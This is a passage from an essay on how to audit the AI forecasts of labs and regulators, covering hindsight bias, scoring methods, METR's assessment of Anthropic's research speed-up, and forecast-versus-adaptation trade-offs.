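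The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) checks three forecasts of the financial year 2024–25, made in July 2020, March 2023 and March 2024, so readers can see whether the forecasts improved as the year approached. The OBR attributes much of the forecast errors to unexpected shocks, above all the energy shock of 2022. That is a better excuse for the 2020 forecast than for the other two, which the OBR made after the shock had begun, though the OBR could still have misjudged how long the effects would last.

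The OBR evaluates its own forecasts. After badly underestimating inflation, the Bank of England brought in an outsider, former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, to review its forecasting. His 2024 review compared the Bank's errors with those of other central banks and outside forecasters and found them similar. He was more critical of how the Bank worked, including its out-of-date software and the weaknesses of its main economic model. His twelve recommendations included publishing more alternative scenarios alongside the central forecast.

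Secret forecasts can be audited too. In 2014 the psychologist David Mandel and the former intelligence analyst Alan Barnes published a study of 1,514 forecasts with numerical probabilities from Canadian intelligence reports. The forecasts were well calibrated and separated likely events from unlikely ones very well. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, as their probabilities were closer to 50% than their knowledge justified. Mandel and Barnes could publish these results without publishing the reports.

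In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues compared old technology forecasts with what happened. Quantitative methods were better at predicting when something would happen, while expert opinion was better at predicting whether it would happen at all. Forecasts were about as likely to be too early as too late. Those in government documents needed more interpretation before anyone could score them, as do most statements by AI regulators.

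### Ways a verdict can be unfair

People who know how something ended find it hard to judge how likely it looked beforehand. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this in 1975 by giving people a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asking how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who had not been told the result gave a British victory 34% on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Another group, falsely told that the Gurkhas had won, gave that outcome 38%, compared with 21% among people told no result. In a second experiment, he asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result, and the bias remained.

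An auditor who knows how popular ChatGPT became tends to think that the European Commission should have foreseen it in 2021. Trying to be fair isn't enough to remove this bias, so the auditor needs dated records of what other informed people expected.

Claims of not having been surprised need the same check. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that this did not surprise him, but that he was surprised how many people, including METR's own team, had not expected it. He mentions that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. An auditor could score Greenblatt's expectation if he recorded it before METR published its estimate, and could credit Mowshowitz if he had recorded a higher one by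 then.

Critics can also make any institution's foresight look poor by discussing only famous surprises. Suppose a lab warned of eight of the ten dangerous capabilities that arrived. A critic who covers only the two it missed will conclude that it foresaw nothing, while its record will look perfect if a press officer covers only the other eight. Both will probably leave out the capabilities the lab expected that never arrived, because nobody writes news stories about those.

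Vague claims are hard to audit fairly because a friendly reader can count almost any outcome as a success and a hostile reader can count it as a failure. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. An auditor could ask two people who haven't seen the outcomes to rewrite each claim as a yes-or-no question. If their questions differ in ways that would change the result, the auditor should record the claim as unscorable.

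A warning can prevent the event it predicts. If a lab warns that criminals will use its next model to break into hospital computer systems, and then restricts access to the model, there may be no attacks. It is fairer to score the forecast that the model could carry out such attacks, because restricting access doesn't change what the model can do. An auditor who only looked for attacks would call the warning a false alarm. A lab might also be so worried that it cancels the model, so it can make its forecast conditional, for example "70% if we train the model as planned". If the lab then doesn't train the model as planned, the auditor doesn't score the forecast.

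Secrecy usually protects the institutions with the worst forecasting records. A lab that publishes 50 forecasts will get some embarrassingly wrong, and it could avoid this by publishing none. An audit should therefore report how many of the relevant capabilities each institution made a forecast about, so that a lack of forecasts counts against it.

Finally, success on short-range questions may not carry over to long-range ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by the research organisation RAND, points out that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check anyone's calibration. Most of those that have resolved are about the near future. Suppose that in any year there is an 80% chance that the current trend in AI progress will continue. Someone who always extends the trend will be right about next year 80% of the time, but right about the next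 five years only about a third of the time. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on near-term questions was also almost uncorrelated with their views about danger by 2100. An auditor should report scores separately for each time horizon and not use one-year results to endorse a ten-year forecast.

### How an audit would run

Suppose that in 2029 a team audits the foresight of an invented lab, Larkfield, and an invented regulator, the Model Safety Board, for the two years from January 2027.

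The team first lists the capabilities the audit will cover. To avoid picking them with hindsight, it takes them from pre-2027 sources, such as labs' safety frameworks, government threat assessments and forecasting sites. The final list has 20 capabilities, including completing a simulated attack on a defended company network in at least five of ten attempts. This method misses capabilities that nobody had thought of, so the team keeps a separate record of important new capabilities that none of the sources had mentioned.

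The team then collects each institution's dated expectations. Public statements are easy to find, but internal probabilities, budget assumptions and testing plans are better evidence of what people really believed. Larkfield may not want competitors to see these. It can keep a forecast private and still prove its date by publishing a hash when it makes the forecast. A hash is a short code computed from the file, and it would change if anyone altered a single character. Years later, the team can check that the file still produces the same code. Larkfield could cheat by publishing hashes of ten different forecasts and revealing only the most accurate one, so it must number the forecasts and reveal them all.

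Next, people who have not seen the forecasts should write the resolution rules. For each capability, the rules specify the test, the success rate, the tools and the most evaluators may spend on each attempt. They also need to define the arrival date. For a lab, a good choice is the day most employees could first use the model. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) describes this as one of the most useful dates in METR's assessment of Anthropic, because it also exists for models the company never released. For a regulator, the arrival date should be the day the lab briefs the regulator or announces the model, whichever comes first.

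The team chooses its baselines before it calculates any scores. It compares Larkfield with a trend line and the median of an outside panel. It compares the Board with the same panel's median and the record of a comparable regulator abroad, for the same reason that Bernanke compared the Bank of England with other central banks.

The team calculates accuracy, lead time and false alarms only after that. It should also grade the reasoning behind the forecasts, since an institution can be right for poor reasons and a score based only on outcomes would miss this. For example, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a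 "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release.

The hardest part is tracing whether forecasts affected decisions. A forecast is useful only if it changes what an institution does, so the team looks for a budget, test, hire or rule that changed after a warning and that cites it. The team also asks the people involved what they would have done if the probability had been half as high. If they would have done the same, the forecast probably didn't matter. RAND's review explains that many forecasts have no effect because officials can learn little from a 20% chance of an event about whether their actions would change that chance. It recommends forecasts that compare what would happen under different policies.

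### A scorecard for a lab and a regulator

Suppose that eight of the 20 capabilities arrived during the two years. The team's results might look like this:

| Measure | Larkfield (lab) | Model Safety Board (regulator) |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities with a dated expectation | 15 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Brier score | 0.17 (trend line: 0.20) | Not scored, as it gave no probabilities |
| Warned of capabilities that arrived | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
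| Warned of capabilities that did not arrive | 4 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Median lead time | 7 months before staff use | 8 months before announcement |
| Safeguards ready before staff use | 3 of 8 | Does not apply |
| Safeguards ready before public release | 7 of 8 | Does not apply |
| Model within the regulator's legal powers | Does not apply | 5 of 8 |
| Binding rule in force at public release | Does not apply | 2 of 8 |
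| Median time from learning of a model to testing it | Does not apply | 5 weeks |
| Warnings that changed a decision | 5 of 10 | 5 of 6 |

Larkfield's skill against the trend line is 0.15, so its forecasts were slightly more accurate than the public trend. With only 15 questions, that could be luck. Its clearer weaknesses are that half its warnings changed nothing and that staff usually worked with dangerous models before the safeguards were ready. An audit based only on public releases would have missed the late safeguards, because they were nearly always ready by the time a model was released.

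The Board's longer lead time isn't directly comparable with Larkfield's, because the Board's is measured to a model's announcement and Larkfield's to its first use by staff. If Larkfield announces each model two months after staff start using it, the Board's warnings came about six months before staff use, a month later than Larkfield's. With only eight arrivals, the difference between six warnings and four could easily be due to chance.

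Failing the Board for having no Brier score would be unfair. Larkfield decides when to train a model and how large to make it, and sees the early results, so it can reasonably be asked for narrow probabilities about its own next model. The Board must write rules that work for several years and for many companies. A better test for the Board is whether those rules covered the right models in time. They did so in only two of the eight cases, but in three of the other six the legislature had never given the Board power over the model. The Board is responsible for the remaining three, and the audit should examine why its rules were late in those cases.

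False alarms also differ in who pays for them. If Larkfield prepares for a capability that never comes, it mostly wastes its own money. The Board's false alarms impose costs on companies that had no say in them, so the auditor may want to give those false alarms more weight. The auditor should choose the weights before seeing the results, and publish the table as well as any total.

### AI forecasters as a check on hindsight

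Auditors could also ask an AI system what was foreseeable. The best systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters on the ForecastBench benchmark, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Unlike a human reviewer, an AI system can be unaware of a famous event if its training data ended before the event.

To judge an expectation from January 2027, the team would choose a model whose training data ended before that month and give it a fixed archive of documents from the time. The team would ask the model how probable each of the 20 capabilities was, repeat each question many times with different wording, and take the median. If the model gave a capability 60% and Larkfield gave it 10%, the lab would need a good explanation. If both gave it 10%, public information probably didn't make the capability look likely. That would be a good excuse for the Board but a weaker one for Larkfield,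 which also had private results.

The main danger is that the AI system has access to information about the outcome. A developer may have updated the model after its stated training cutoff. A web page from 2026 may contain a paragraph added in 2028, and a search engine may rank a page highly because later events made it important. The choice of questions can also reveal the outcome. If the team asked only about capabilities that arrived, a model could score well by always giving a high probability.

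The team can test for leaks by comparing the model's forecasts on questions from before and after the end of its training data. Suppose that on the earlier questions the model gives an average probability of 70% to capabilities that arrived and 20% to those that didn't, but on the later ones it gives 50% and 30%. The drop in the gap from 50 points to 20 suggests that some of the earlier answers leaked from the training data into its forecasts, although the later questions might just be harder.

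This method works only for the recent past. An auditor studying what the European Commission should have expected in April 2021 would need a good AI forecaster with no training data from after that month, and the models of that time were poor forecasters. A new model trained only on old text might work, but it would be expensive, and the developer would have to remove every document with a wrong date.

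Running AI forecasters in advance avoids the problem. In January 2027, auditors could put all 20 questions to models from several companies and publish the answers, years before anyone knew the results. They should use several companies' models because relying on Larkfield's own model to assess Larkfield would create a conflict of interest. The baseline would still not be fully independent, since the models were trained on many of the same documents and may share the same mistakes. For example, if most experts in the training data expected slow progress, the models may predict slow progress too.

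### What METR could see inside Anthropic

An audit like Larkfield's depends on access that labs have rarely given. Anthropic has gone further than most. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. The company argued that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help criminals or competitors, but that outsiders could examine the evidence and report their conclusions. It also said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

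According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models, although Brinsa reports that METR hadn't asked to try those models.

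METR had better terms for the November assessment than for a smaller review it published two weeks earlier. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but didn't, and it redacted nothing. In the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted information.

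Anthropic used that right on most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about 2 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The benchmark evidence METR could publish gives anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis. Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasons for settling on 2.

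According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions also covered details of forecasts, which an audit of foresight needs most. METR's list of what it saw, which Mowshowitz quotes, includes "forecasts of a future model's metrics", so Anthropic does forecast its models and an outsider has read some of the forecasts. Anthropic has a reasonable case for keeping them secret while the model is in training, since they could show competitors how much a new method improves a model. That case becomes much weaker once the model is public. METR could then publish the forecasts next to the results. If even that revealed too much, METR could publish only a skill score, much as Mandel and Barnes published accuracy figures for secret intelligence reports.

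A lab's public statements can also differ from its private estimates. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI had sped up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A fuller version, which METR read in confidence, put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement may have been accurate, but it would have left readers with a lower estimate than Anthropic's own staff had. An auditor should score the private estimate as a forecast and report how it differs from the public statement as a matter of candour.

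The difference mattered because Anthropic's framework has a threshold at a doubling of the pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that the company told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic had already crossed it. If so, the company warned investors after crossing the threshold rather than shortly before. Separately, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had crossed an early warning threshold at the time, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

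Auditors need checking as well. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions, a risk that gives any evaluator a reason to soften its criticism. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can judge whether an evaluator is competent or just friendly to the lab. Where secrecy prevents that, a second group with the same access could repeat the analysis. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should obtain the unredacted report.

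### Anthropic's proposed measurements

If labs regularly published figures on their AI development, auditors would need less special access. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measurements and gave first results from inside the company. They cover how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

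Wheatley (2026) explains the reasoning behind each metric in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. The first should show whether research moves from AI that "collaborates" with people to a stage where "AI leads", for instance by choosing which directions to pursue. The second responds to the growing use of agents, which may split a job into dozens of tasks and hand them to other agents. Computing power shows where a company is putting its effort, and Anthropic calls it one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research.

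No outside organisation has fully verified Anthropic's measurements yet. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR reached a conclusion. Anthropic's proposal includes a plan for several outside organisations to verify the measurements.

These figures describe the present, so they don't show whether Anthropic anticipated anything. They would be much more useful if the company published them every quarter, using the same method, along with a forecast of the next quarter's values. An auditor could score those forecasts within months, and other labs could publish their own. The forecasts would have to be conditional on policy, because Anthropic expects the numbers to change if labs agree to slow down. The company could also add a sealed forecast of its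 next model's test results, which would take little extra work because METR has already seen forecasts of this kind.

### Would fast adaptation be enough?

A serious objection to auditing forecasts is that accuracy may be the wrong thing to reward. Most forecasters have done badly on AI, so perhaps institutions should learn to respond quickly to new capabilities instead of trying to predict them.

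A simple calculation supports part of the objection. If an institution starts preparing as soon as it has a warning, or else when it notices the capability, then

months unprotected = months needed to prepare − months of warning

with zero as the lowest possible value. A regulator that needs twelve months to prepare and gets nine months' warning leaves people unprotected for three months. One that needs only two months and gets no warning leaves them unprotected for two, so the faster regulator does slightly better despite having no foresight.

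But the fast regulator has to notice the capability on the day it arrives. If the regulator takes four months to notice, equivalent to a warning of minus four months, people are unprotected for six months. A lab can use a model internally for months before outsiders hear of it, and even the lab may be unsure whether the model has crossed a threshold, as Anthropic was in 2026. Adaptation therefore needs good detection, which an audit can measure.

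Some preparations also can't be made quickly. The European Union's duties for general-purpose models began 32 months after ChatGPT's release. Legislators working twice as fast would still have needed 16 months, long enough for time horizons to grow about 22-fold at their late-2026 pace. Britain's quick test of Claude Mythos Preview relied on an institute that the government had set up years earlier because it correctly expected that models worth testing would come. Most fast responses depend on a broad forecast like this, which takes little effort to make.

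RAND's review accepts much of the objection. It recommends that governments plan for several possible futures, as defence planners do for a war over Taiwan, instead of arguing over exact probabilities. It also recommends triggers, which are observable events that make an institution reconsider its plans, so nobody has to predict a date. One of its examples is an AI system that completes, without help, software projects that last several weeks. Kaplan describes a similar idea from OpenAI's Pachocki that doesn't require a predicted date either. Each lab would commit not to go past a certain pretraining loss until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

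Setting a trigger still requires a forecast, because somebody has to decide in advance which event matters and estimate how much time will be left after it. If a government needs a year to respond and the dangerous capability comes six months after the trigger, the trigger was set too late. An auditor can check the interval between the trigger and the capability afterwards, in the same way as a lead time.

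Foresight matters most where preparation is slow, as with laws, or where the first failure would do great harm, as with biological weapons. Speed matters more where an institution can respond in days and undo a mistaken response, as when a lab restricts access to a model. An audit can test speed without waiting for a real emergency. The auditors could give the Model Safety Board a description of an invented model, without notice, and record how long it took to arrange a test, brief ministers and draft an order. If the Board needed five weeks for the test and eleven months for the order, it would know how much warning it needed from its forecasters.
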